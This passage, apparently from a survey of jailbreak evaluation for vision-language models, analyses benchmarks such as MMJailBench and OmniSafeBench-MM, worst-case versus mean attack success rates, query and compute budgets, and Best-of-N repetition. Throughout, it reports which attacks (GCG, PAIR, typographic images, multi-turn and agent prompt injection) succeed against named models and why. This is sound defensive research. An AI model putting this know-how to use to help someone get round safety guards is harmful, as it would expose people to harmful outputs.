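Images had a smaller effect, which depended on what they showed. Without an image, 34.8% of cases succeeded. An authorization document raised this to 47.7%, while blank images, noise and nature photographs added at most about two percentage points. The document may have increased compliance because it looked official.

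Attacks succeeded less often on average when the instruction was written in an image (40.6%) than when it was given as ordinary text (50.7%). Misreading explains only a small part of the gap, because the rates were still 42.3% and 50.9% after excluding cases that the model misunderstood. This suggests that when FigStep works, the list format may contribute more than the image does. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment used a similar format and not FigStep itself.

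In the paper's own figures, success rates differed more between behaviors than between wordings for 14 of the 16 models, so its claim that wording is the dominant source of variation needs some qualification. That comparison is not quite fair, though, because the gap between the highest and lowest of 272 behaviors, with 60 cases each, will tend to be wider than the gap between the highest and lowest of six wordings, with 2,720 cases each. Among the three factors that change how a request is presented, wording had the widest range of success rates for every model except LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which was more sensitive to the carrier.

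Results from a smaller version with 1,500 cases differed from those of the full one by only 0.79 percentage points on average, so developers could rerun the smaller version after each model update at much lower cost. But it covers the same kinds of input, so it leaves the same attacks untested.

### Why fixed cases cannot bound an adaptive attacker

A fixed test set F is a small part of A, the set of all inputs that the threat model allows. For a behavior b, let s(x, b) be 1 if input x gets harmful help and 0 if it does not. Assuming for simplicity that the system always gives the same answer to the same input:

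max over x in F of s(x, b) ≤ max over x in A of s(x, b)

The inequality holds because every input in F is also in A. An attacker who reads the model's answers can then try inputs outside F. Adding fixed cases can raise the left-hand side but cannot make it an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. *MMJailBench* acknowledges this and describes its wordings as probes rather than an exhaustive set of attacks.

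Neither *MMJailBench* nor *OmniSafeBench-MM* can substitute for the other. In *MMJailBench*, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 2.17% of the time overall and 8.8% of the time with the most effective wording. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, MML succeeded against GPT-5 on 15.3% of requests. The benchmarks use different requests and scoring rules, so the exact gap means little, but 8.8% was clearly not the upper limit. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, *MMJailBench* gave the higher rate. Its fixed wordings averaged 62%, while the strongest attack reported in *OmniSafeBench-MM* reached 52.2%.

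The 2.17% is also an average over the 60 versions of each request. On GPT-5, the gap between the highest and lowest success rates for individual requests was 13.3 percentage points, so at least one request succeeded in eight or more of its 60 versions. Someone making that request would need only one version to succeed.

Saved attacks can also fail on the model they were selected on. The harder part of VLJailbreakBench contains cases selected because they had worked on GPT-4o mini, but only 72.2% succeeded on that model in the benchmark's own evaluation. Random variation, a model update or a different judge could each explain the failures. The success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 19.7%. Nobody had searched for inputs against Claude, so this figure measures how well attacks on GPT-4o mini transfer, and a direct search could succeed much more often.

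### Sound, video and longer conversations

None of the seven benchmarks tests audio or video. *MMJailBench* describes a 2025 benchmark for audio-visual models, Omni-SafetyBench, that presents the same harmful requests through different combinations of media and checks whether the model responds consistently. This can show in which medium a model's safeguards are weakest. Running a portfolio of attacks on that medium is a separate task, because a model that refuses plain spoken requests might still comply with disguised ones.

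Results on still images are a weak guide to results on video. An attacker could spread a request over several frames so that no single frame looks harmful, or put part of it in the soundtrack. A guard model that checks only sampled frames might miss both. These attacks are hypothetical, but current image benchmarks can't detect them.

Multi-turn conversations with images are another gap. The seven multi-turn attacks in *OpenRT* use only text, and its image attacks all make their request in a single turn. VLJailbreakBench came from a multi-round search, but each saved case is a single turn.

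The text results suggest that this gap matters. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack in which several AI agents cooperate, succeeded on 75.5% of requests against GPT-5.2 and 47.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. RedQueen, which also uses several turns, never succeeded on either model, so extra turns are not enough by themselves. None of the seven benchmarks includes the multi-turn image attack by Choi and colleagues, which would be a natural addition.

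### Combined attacks and newer models

The benchmarks mostly run each attack separately, but an attacker can combine them. *OmniSafeBench-MM* ran five attacks only on an undefended MiniGPT-4, including JPS, which belongs to two attack families. None of the seven benchmarks includes the Multi-Faceted Attack by Yang and colleagues.

*MMJailBench* combines a wording, a picture and a carrier in every case. But its tables average over the factors they don't list, so they show which wording and which picture work best on a model, but not which pairing does. A request worded as a story might work well with one kind of picture and badly with another. The full set of responses would show this, and publishing success rates for each combination would make the benchmark more useful to evaluators.

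The results also become outdated quickly. The newest models in *MMJailBench*, such as Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, are from early 2026. Its models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025. None of the results covered here from the seven benchmarks are for a model released after early 2026, so they are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. The change in MML's success rate between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 shows how much a result can change from one version to the next.

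## Combining results across attacks into one worst-case figure

Benchmarks usually publish a success rate for each attack but no combined figure. In *OpenRT*, for example, 35 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mean success rate of 13.44%, and the strongest reached 75%. Neither figure gives the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. That share was at least 75% and may have been 100%.

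### Three summaries of the same results

Suppose an evaluator runs k attacks on the same n behaviors and the same system. Let s(a, b) be 1 if attack a breaks behavior b and 0 if it does not. The success rate of one attack, and three ways to summarize the whole portfolio, are then:

- ASR(a) = average over b of s(a, b)
- mean ASR = average over a of ASR(a)
- strongest-attack ASR = max over a of ASR(a)
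- worst-case ASR = average over b of [max over a of s(a, b)]

The table shows invented results for ten behaviors and one attack from each family.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Search-based | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Typographic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
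| Compositional | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| At least one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

The mean ASR is 30%, the strongest-attack ASR is 50% and the worst-case ASR is 80%. Strongest-attack ASR is the highest row average, while worst-case ASR is the average of each column's highest value.

Each figure describes a different attacker. The mean fits someone who picks an attack at random for every request. Strongest-attack ASR fits someone who uses the best overall attack for every request. Worst-case ASR fits someone who wants a specific answer and keeps trying attacks until one works. This last attacker is usually the concern in safety evaluations, and has no reason to stop if the best overall attack fails.

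The separate success rates limit what the worst-case ASR can be. Let w(b) be the highest value in the column for behavior b. It is at least as large as every value in the column, no larger than their sum, and never more than 1:

s(a, b) ≤ w(b) ≤ min(1, s(1, b) + s(2, b) + … + s(k, b))

Averaging over the behaviors turns these values into rates. The left-hand inequality holds for every attack, so it also holds for the strongest one:

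strongest-attack ASR ≤ worst-case ASR ≤ min(1, ASR(1) + ASR(2) + … + ASR(k))

The worst case equals the lower bound if the weaker attacks break only behaviors that the strongest attack also breaks, and it equals the sum of the rates if no two attacks break the same behavior. In the invented table, the rates add up to 120%, so the upper bound is 100%. The lower bound is 50%, and the true worst case is 80%.

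### Why published averages are not enough

The exact worst case depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap, which their average success rates don't show. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two attacks and two test inputs. Each attack fools the model on a different input, so each has a success rate of 50% and together they reach 100%. If both attacks had worked on the same input, each rate would still be 50%, and so would the combined rate.

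The strongest attack's ASR can fall further below the worst-case ASR as the number of attacks grows. If 100 attacks each break a different one of 100 behaviors, the strongest-attack ASR is 1% and the worst-case ASR is 100%.

An obvious shortcut is to assume that the attacks succeed independently of each other, which gives:

estimated worst-case ASR = 1 − [1 − ASR(1)] × [1 − ASR(2)] × … × [1 − ASR(k)]

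Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, provide data for checking this estimate on text-only models. They ran PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another, with three sets of instructions for the attacking model. After three rounds against Mistral-7B, the three versions had succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. Assuming independence gives a combined rate of 93%, fairly close to the measured 88%.

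The estimate was much less accurate for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 settings on Llama-3.1-8B, the mean ASR was 2.69%, the strongest setting reached 17% and the combined rate was 43%. Assuming that the settings succeed independently would have given at least 62%. The successes overlap more than chance would predict, probably because some requests are easy for many settings and others are hard for all of them. An evaluator therefore needs the full table of results for each behavior under each attack to calculate the worst case.

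### From image classifiers to jailbreaks

The measure comes from earlier research on image classifiers. Goodfellow called it attack bundling and added it to CleverHans, a software library for testing attacks on classifiers. He did not present the principle as new. Choosing the strongest attack for each case was already common in computer security, and Athalye and colleagues had briefly described it for classifiers.

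A few months later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, included the measure in a checklist for testing defenses. They recommended taking the most damaging attack for each example and then averaging over the examples, partly because separate rates often fail to rank two defenses. Defense A may do better against one attack and defense B against another. A per-example worst case gives each defense a single number, and these numbers can be compared if both defenses face the same threat model. They also acknowledged that the strongest single attack often comes very close to this number in practice.

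Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned the advice into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if at least one succeeds. Two of the attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent, the third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search. In the main tests, on 49 models, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

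Most of that improvement came from having at least one attack that worked well on each model. On one defended model, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. Combining all four attacks lowered it only slightly more, to 18.50%. For most models, the combined figure was within half a percentage point of the strongest single attack, and the largest gap was about two points. This supports the concession by Carlini and colleagues.

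Jailbreaks have shown larger gaps. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested text attacks on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. It also reported an "adaptive attack" that succeeds on a request if any of 28 attacks does. This is adaptive only in that the attack can differ between requests, a weaker condition than designing an attack against a particular defense.

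Against Claude v1.3, the strongest attack succeeded on 84% of the requests and the combination on all of them. The 28 attacks averaged about 17%, partly because 12 of them never worked, including some control versions that the researchers expected to be weak. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of requests against GPT-4 and on none against Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, but Claude remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

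The gap also appeared on a larger set of 317 requests that the team had not seen while designing the attacks. Combining just three attacks raised the success rate from 89% to 99% on Claude v1.3 and from 93% to 96% on GPT-4.

The difference between the two fields probably comes from the attacks. AutoAttack's four components all search the same small region around each image, so a good one finds most of what the others would. Jailbreaks change the wording, the format or the picture in different ways, so there is little reason to expect one method to succeed on all the cases where another does.

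### Worst-case results for vision-language models

The mean and the worst case also differ widely for vision-language models. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks on two open vision-language models. Five attacks disguise the request in text, for example as computer code or formal logic, and six put it in an image. They used 100 HarmBench behaviors and counted a behavior as broken if any attack succeeded.

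Without a defense, the worst-case ASR was 89% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94% on InternVL3-8B. Adding the best of five guard models reduced it to 66% and 82%. The mean ASR for the guarded systems was 17% to 20%, about a quarter of the worst case. An attacker with all 11 methods could still get answers to most requests, but a reader who saw only the mean might conclude that the guards stopped most of them.

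The mean and worst-case ASR can change in opposite directions. SemanticSmooth is a defense that paraphrases the input several times and takes a vote on the results. A setting that altered the input more heavily weakened eight of the 11 attacks and lowered the mean ASR from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the worst-case ASR rose from 81% to 83%. That rise is only two behaviors out of 100, and repeated runs of other configurations in the study differed by up to ten points, so it is weak evidence that the heavier setting is less safe, and the fall in the mean is equally weak evidence that it is safer.

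### Two defenses that the published rates cannot rank

*OmniSafeBench-MM* publishes average rates for each attack but no table of results for individual behaviors. Its appendix summarizes and sorts models by their mean attack success rate (ASR). The results for two defenses on GPT-4o show how uncertain this leaves the worst-case figure. QGuard is a guard model that screens requests before they reach the main model. MLLM-Protector checks the answer and, if it finds harm, has a second model rewrite it.

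| Measure | QGuard | MLLM-Protector |
|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ | 18.67% | 14.87% |
| FigStep | 2.60% | 4.60% |
| MML | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| HIMRD | 1.13% | 3.73% |
| Mean ASR | 5.63% | 5.87% |
| Strongest-attack ASR (lower bound on worst case) | 18.67% | 14.87% |
| Sum of rates (upper bound on worst case) | 22.53% | 23.47% |

QGuard looks slightly better on mean ASR, and MLLM-Protector looks better on ASR under the strongest attack. The worst-case ASR is between 18.67% and 22.53% for QGuard and between 14.87% and 23.47% for MLLM-Protector. These ranges overlap, so either defense could have the lower worst case.

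Which defense is better depends on whether the four attacks break the same requests. If FigStep, MML and HIMRD succeeded only where CS-DJ also did, MLLM-Protector is better by almost four percentage points. If no two attacks broke the same request, QGuard is better by about one point. If the attacks succeed independently, the worst-case figure is 21.8% for QGuard and 22.0% for MLLM-Protector, practically a tie. The results from Maple and colleagues suggest that real successes overlap more than independence implies, which would favor MLLM-Protector, but those results come from text attacks on other models.

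Published averages can still settle some comparisons. The benchmark tested 11 other defenses of this kind on GPT-4o, and for ten of them at least one attack succeeded more than 27% of the time. Those ten must have a higher worst-case ASR than QGuard or MLLM-Protector, however much the attacks' successes overlap. The exception is Llama Guard 3, whose strongest-attack ASR was 19.93%. Its mean ASR was 13.6%, more than twice QGuard's, but its worst-case ASR could in principle be lower than QGuard's.

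### Objections to the worst-case figure

Adding an attack can raise the worst-case ASR but never lower it, because the worst case is the highest ASR among the attacks tested. A developer who tests 20 attacks may therefore report a worse figure than one who tests three, which seems to put careful developers at a disadvantage.

But a lower bound should rise when a longer test finds more successful attacks. Each additional success is a real weakness that the shorter test missed, provided the judge is right. Most of the 12 text defenses that Nasr and colleagues re-examined originally had reported attack success rates near zero, so a low early figure can be far below the eventual one. Running the same attacks, with the same budgets, on both systems avoids the unfair comparison.

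A more serious problem is that the figure can't distinguish between systems that both reach 100%. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both scored 100% on the 32 requests in *Jailbroken*, although individual attacks affected them very differently. To compare systems at that level, an evaluator needs another measure, such as the effort required to break each behavior.

Each added attack also gives the judge another chance to make an error, and a single false positive is enough to mark a behavior as broken. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that selecting the best of many responses can amplify a judge's mistakes. Part of the increase may come from making more attempts, since a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes comply on a second try with the same attack.

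The choice of attacks can determine the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues tested a preprocessor that decodes disguised requests before a guard model sees them, using five guards on two models. With all 11 attacks, none of the ten comparisons showed a statistically significant reduction in worst-case ASR after correction for multiple tests. Without CodeAttack, which disguises requests as computer code, nine of the ten showed a significant reduction. The portfolio has no attacks that optimize pixels, so even the results with all 11 attacks don't give a worst case for that family.

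The worst-case figure depends on which attacks are included, which is a reason to name them next to the figure and to recalculate it with each one left out. Switching to the mean would not solve the problem, because the mean also depends on the choice of attacks and is easier to manipulate. Adding three copies of the gradient attack to the invented table would lower the mean ASR from 30% to about 26%. If the copies gave identical results, the worst-case ASR would stay at 80%.

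Some attackers cannot try every attack. Goodfellow notes that a service may ban accounts that appear to be testing attacks, and that an attacker may have too little time to run them all. If a defense is random, an input that worked once may fail when the attacker uses it again. These limits matter less for jailbreaks than for some other attacks, since one harmful answer may be all the attacker wants. An attacker with a private copy of an open model can also test without being detected. When a limit does apply, the evaluator can calculate the worst case over only the attacks that are possible within it. In the invented table, leaving out the gradient attack gives a worst-case ASR of 70% for an attacker with black-box access.

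A single figure also does not show which attack family succeeded, which developers need to know to fix the problem. The separate rates help, but they do not show how much the worst-case ASR would fall if one attack stopped working. To find this, the evaluator can count the behaviors that only that attack breaks. In the invented table, only the search-based attack breaks behaviors 2 and 4, so blocking it completely would lower the worst-case ASR from 80% to 60%, even though its own success rate is 50%.

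*Blind, Not Weak* reports that, with the preprocessor in place, CodeAttack was the only attack to succeed on 18% to 27% of behaviors, depending on the guard. An attack that scatters the request across a grid of images was the only one to succeed on 6% to 13%, and no other attack was the only one to succeed on more than 6%. The researchers could see from these counts where the remaining weaknesses were.

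The same kind of record can show which defenses are worth combining. The preprocessor and SemanticSmooth failed on almost entirely different behaviors, and using both reduced the worst-case ASR to 30%, compared with 43% for the best configuration in the main experiment. The combination still refused 84% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, so it would be hard to use in a real product.

Goodfellow also recommends using separate rates to detect gradient masking, for which the combined figure is no substitute. Keeping the full table makes all of these calculations possible with little extra work, since the evaluator has already generated and judged the responses. Reconstructing the table later is much harder. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had to run new experiments for *Comparison requires valid measurement* because reanalyzing existing logs was not enough.

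### When a weighted mean is the right figure

Worst-case ASR counts an attack that needs the model's weights and days of computation the same as a picture anyone could make in a minute. It can fairly be criticized for ignoring how likely each attack is. Likelihood matters less when the question is whether a determined person can get harmful help, because that person will look for whatever works. An attack that is rare today can also become common once someone publishes it or builds it into a tool.

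A company may have a different question, such as what share of the jailbreak attempts on its service currently succeed. A weighted mean answers that:

weighted mean ASR = p(1) × ASR(1) + p(2) × ASR(2) + … + p(k) × ASR(k)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts that use attack a, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose 70% of attempts on the system in the invented table are typographic, 20% compositional and 10% search-based, with no gradient attacks. The weighted mean is then 14% + 6% + 5% = 25%. The company could use this figure to estimate how many incidents to expect or how many people it needs to review them.

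The weights have to come from evidence about real attempts, and the test requests should resemble the ones attackers make. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate has a clear meaning only when the evaluator has specified the threat model, including the distribution of harmful requests the rate is meant to represent. The ordinary mean ASR weights every attack equally, which would be right only if attackers chose evenly among the methods the evaluator included. Even well-founded weights can become outdated quickly, because attackers who find that one method works will use it more often.

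Worst-case ASR takes the worst result over attacks for each behavior and then averages over behaviors, so a successful request for help with a biological weapon counts the same as one for an insulting joke. *OmniSafeBench-MM* warns that aggregate safety metrics can hide rare failures with severe consequences, and a worst-case ASR of 2% could consist entirely of such failures. An evaluator can give severe behaviors more weight or report a separate worst-case ASR for each category of harm.

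## Query and compute budgets

A worst-case figure depends on which attacks the evaluator chose and how long each one ran. Budgets are hard to compare because attacks use different resources, and the choice of unit can change which attack or model looks stronger.

### What an attack spends

An attack can require calls to the system under test, gradient steps on the attacker's own hardware, text from an attacker model, generated images, calls to a judge and hours of human work. The table shows how much three attacks differ in their use of these resources on one behavior. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a text attack that adds a short suffix to the request and uses gradients to choose which suffix tokens to replace.

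| Attack | Model evaluations per behavior | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed typographic image | 1 | Drawing the image |
| IDEATOR on MiniGPT-4 | 5.34 on average, 21 at most | An attacker-model call and a generated image for each attempt |
| GCG | 256,000 | A gradient calculation at each of 500 steps, and access to the weights |

The figure for GCG comes from its usual settings, which Nasr and colleagues give as 500 steps with 512 candidate suffixes per step. The maximum for *IDEATOR* comes from seven separate sequences of up to three rounds each.

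GCG makes about 48,000 times as many queries as IDEATOR, but this ratio is misleading because the queries differ. GCG's queries run on the attacker's own copy of a model, where no provider can see or limit them, and most only check how likely a short target phrase is. Each IDEATOR query produces a full answer from the target. A provider's limit of 20 requests a day would hardly slow GCG, but it could delay IDEATOR on the harder behaviors.

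Most of these resources can be measured in money, but prices change and differ between providers. Computation is a more stable unit, but outsiders cannot calculate it for a closed model of unknown size, and it does not measure human work. No single unit suits all four attack families, so a report should list calls to the target model separately from the attacker's own computation, and add human hours where people wrote or selected the attacks.

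### One-off costs

Some attacks cost a lot to prepare and almost nothing to reuse. If preparation costs F, n behaviors share it, and each behavior then costs v, the cost per behavior is:

F/n + v

If a universal image takes ten hours to compute on one graphics processor (GPU) and is used for 100 behaviors, the compute time averages six minutes per behavior. An attacker who wants only one answer still needs the full ten hours.

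UMK and IDEATOR did equally well against MiniGPT-4, but UMK reuses one image and suffix for every request, while IDEATOR starts again each time. UMK's average budget per behavior therefore falls as the test set grows, unlike IDEATOR's. Reporting only the average hides this difference, so evaluators should report the fixed budget F and the per-behavior budget v separately.

A compute budget can also miss the computation used to prepare an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as needing no computation. The paper argues that such attacks have limited value because developers are likely to block them in newer models. That is reasonable for a well-known prompt, but an attacker can still use it until the developer blocks it.

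### Comparing attacks at equal computation

For models of known size, researchers often measure computation in FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations. A model with P parameters needs about 2 × P × L operations to process L tokens, and calculating gradients takes about twice as many again. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used this unit to compare three text attacks: GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates that disguise the request. They measured how much computation each attack needed, on average per behavior, to break half of the behaviors. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

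| Attack | ASR after ten steps | Computation to break half (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
| Templates | 94% | 22.8 |

All three attacks broke most behaviors within ten steps, but GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates to break half the behaviors. GCG's ten steps, with 128 candidates each, used 1,280 evaluations. That is only 0.5% of its usual budget, so the results do not show how well GCG performs in a full run.

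Measuring attack effort in computation can also make a larger model look more resistant than it is. Breaking half the behaviors with GCG took 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version. Most of that increase would occur even if both models needed the same number of steps, because each step takes more computation on a larger model. The larger model did resist somewhat better: GCG's success rate after ten steps was 73%, compared with 99% on the smaller one.

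The ranking of two models can depend on the budget, so a test at a single budget can miss a reversal. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Under PAIR, the original was safer at small budgets and the safety-trained version was safer at larger ones.

How an attack divides its computation also matters. GCG normally uses almost all of its budget to improve the prompt, then generates one answer. According to Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, that answer accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation. They ran five text attacks on four open models, saved every intermediate prompt and sampled many answers to each, which let them compare different ways of dividing the same budget.

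Shifting computation from optimization to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation, or matched the original success rate with as little as one hundredth of it. In the same work, many common optimization methods had little effect on how harmful the answers were. An evaluator who gives a gradient attack a large compute budget but samples only one answer may therefore be wasting most of that budget.

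*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compared four kinds of attack by the computation they used and also found that prompt-based methods were more efficient than optimization. These results are all for text and may not carry over to images, which suit gradient attacks better than text does. Ehghaghi and colleagues list multimodal systems among the cases that still need testing.

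### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The simplest way to spend a query budget is to repeat the request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that does this with small random changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The attack needs only black-box access and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

The image version writes the request in a picture and randomly varies the font, color, size, position and background. The audio version changes the speed, pitch or volume of recorded requests and adds noise, speech or music. The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and allowed 7,200 attempts on each. They read every answer that the automatic judge had marked as a success.

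| Model | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | – |
| GPT-4o (Realtime version for audio) | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 59% |
| DiVA, an open audio model | – | 87% |

The attack succeeded less often with images than with text. On GPT-4o, the text version reached an 87% success rate with the same number of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a harmful answer when it was sent the same plain picture of each request 500 times. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are poor evidence about current systems, but they show how much a test with one typographic image can miss.

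On average, images that had succeeded once produced harmful answers again in 25% of repeats, and audio inputs did so in 15%. Because the attack succeeds partly by chance, an evaluator who saves the successful images and sends each one once to the same model will probably measure a much lower success rate than the original search did.

With text, the attack cost only $9 for 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o and succeeded on about half of the requests. Hughes and colleagues also used a language model to find an opening text that helped with many requests. Adding it to the text in the pictures raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32% to 70%. One search for such an opening takes up to 120 calls to the target (30 rounds of four requests), which is less than one call for each of the 159 requests in the test set.

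### Estimating ASR at N from stored attempts

ASR at N is the share of behaviors for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Running exactly N attempts once gives a noisy figure, because chance affects whether a success falls within them. A better method is to record M attempts on each behavior, with M at least as large as N, and calculate the expected ASR if the attacker had made only N of them.

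Suppose k of the M attempts on a behavior succeed. There are C(M, N) ways to choose N attempts from M, and C(M − k, N) of these contain no success. The estimate is therefore:

ASR at N = average over behaviors of [1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)]

If N is larger than M − k, every selection contains a success and the term in brackets is 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for repeated jailbreak attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2021 work by Mark Chen and colleagues on testing models that write code.

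For a behavior with two successes in 100 stored attempts, the calculation is:

- N = 10: 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) = 19.1%
- N = 50: 1 − (50 × 49)/(100 × 99) = 75.3%

A common shortcut is to treat the observed rate of 2% as exact and calculate 1 − (1 − 0.02)^N. This gives 18.3% for ten attempts and only 63.6% for 50. The estimate is too low on average, and the error can be large when N is close to M.

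The formula requires the evaluator to finish all M attempts, even after one succeeds. It also assumes that the attempts are independent. Best-of-N meets this condition, but IDEATOR does not, because each round uses the answer from the previous one. An evaluator could still apply the formula to IDEATOR's separate sequences by counting each sequence as one attempt, then multiplying the number of attempts by the queries per sequence to get the total query count.

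A behavior with no successes contributes zero at every N, but that does not prove it is safe. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but a 99.3% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed.

### Why the single-attempt rate is not enough

Two systems with the same ASR for one attempt can respond very differently to repeated attempts. Suppose every behavior on system A has a 1% chance of breaking at each attempt. On system B, 1% of behaviors always break and the rest never do. Both have an ASR of 1% for a single attempt. After 100 attempts:

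- System A: 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%
- System B: 1%

What matters is how the chance of success varies between behaviors. In general, if p is the chance of success on one attempt at a given behavior, then:

ASR at N = average over behaviors of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The single-attempt ASR is just the average of p, which many different sets of values can produce.

*Depth, Not Breadth* compares two defenses on Gemma-2-9B. SAGE, a text defense that tells the model to judge a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate guard model, stopped 95.6%. Yet after 100 attempts on each of 100 behaviors, SAGE had failed on 12 behaviors and the guard on 10, probably because the attempts that got past the guard were concentrated on a few behaviors.

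The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared the text version of Best-of-N with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes, on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but Best-of-N overtook it at 15. After 1,000 attempts, Best-of-N had succeeded on 93% of behaviors and ADV-LLM on 75%, according to the HarmBench classifier. Comparing attacks by number of attempts also favors ADV-LLM, because it leaves out the compute used to train the model.

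The difference can be even larger when the attacker learns from failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections in web content on seven AI agents. The attacker succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks on the first attempt, and on 31% to 95% when allowed up to 64 attempts, revised in response to the agent. Attacks succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 5 than GPT-5.5 on the first attempt (2.05% vs. 0.49%) but much less often after the full search (31% vs. 65%), so the first-attempt rates would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

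### When N attempts are really one

Repeating an attack is useful only if something changes between attempts. The input can change, as when Best-of-N redraws the image, or the model or its defense can behave randomly. If a model always gives the same answer to the same image, sending that image 100 times provides no more information than sending it once.

Zhang and colleagues found this error in their own work on text models. One of their attacks produced the same prompt every time, and they had set the target's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. The responses still differed slightly because of how the software grouped requests, so the stored data looked normal. They then set the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

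They recommend counting the distinct responses to each behavior, dividing by N and reporting the median. After the correction, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low value can signal a mistake but doesn't prove one, because a working guard model may return the same refusal every time. The check can also miss small differences in wording between answers that are otherwise the same.

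A defense can also supply the randomness. With SAGE, the refusal decision comes from the same random process that generates the answer, so each repeat gives the attacker a new decision. Code-disguised requests got past SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B in 4.7% of single attempts, but succeeded on 67% of behaviors within 100 attempts. Image defenses with random steps, such as JailGuard, could have a similar weakness, so even a fixed image is worth repeating against them.

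An attack can use its query budget to try new inputs or to draw more answers to the same input. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, modeled the two separately for five open text models. At first, an extra answer helped about as much as an extra variation of the prompt. By the paper's fitted values, it began to help less after about two answers per variation on Llama-3.1-8B and about 15 on Gemma-2-9B. An evaluator should therefore record how many different images an attack used and how many answers it drew from each.

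### Whether success follows a power law

Running thousands of attempts on every behavior is expensive, so researchers have looked for a formula that predicts large budgets from small ones. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted their results well:

−log(ASR at N) = a × N^(−b)

The curve's constants, a and b, depend on the model and the type of input. Fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result at 7,200 gave an average error of 6.3 percentage points for images and 2.5 for audio.

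Feng and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this pattern. They assumed that the chance of success varies between behaviors according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of behaviors that remain unbroken is then approximately:

1 − ASR at N ≈ c × N^(−α)

The exponent α depends on how many behaviors have a chance of success close to zero. Given a measured result after n attempts, the prediction is:

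ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of behaviors break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that about 84% will break within 1,000. In twelve tests on text models, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that treats observed rates as exact.

Two other groups disagree that a single power law is enough. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that it described plain repeated requests, but that strong attacks on weaker models needed an extra exponential term:

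1 − ASR at N ≈ c × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

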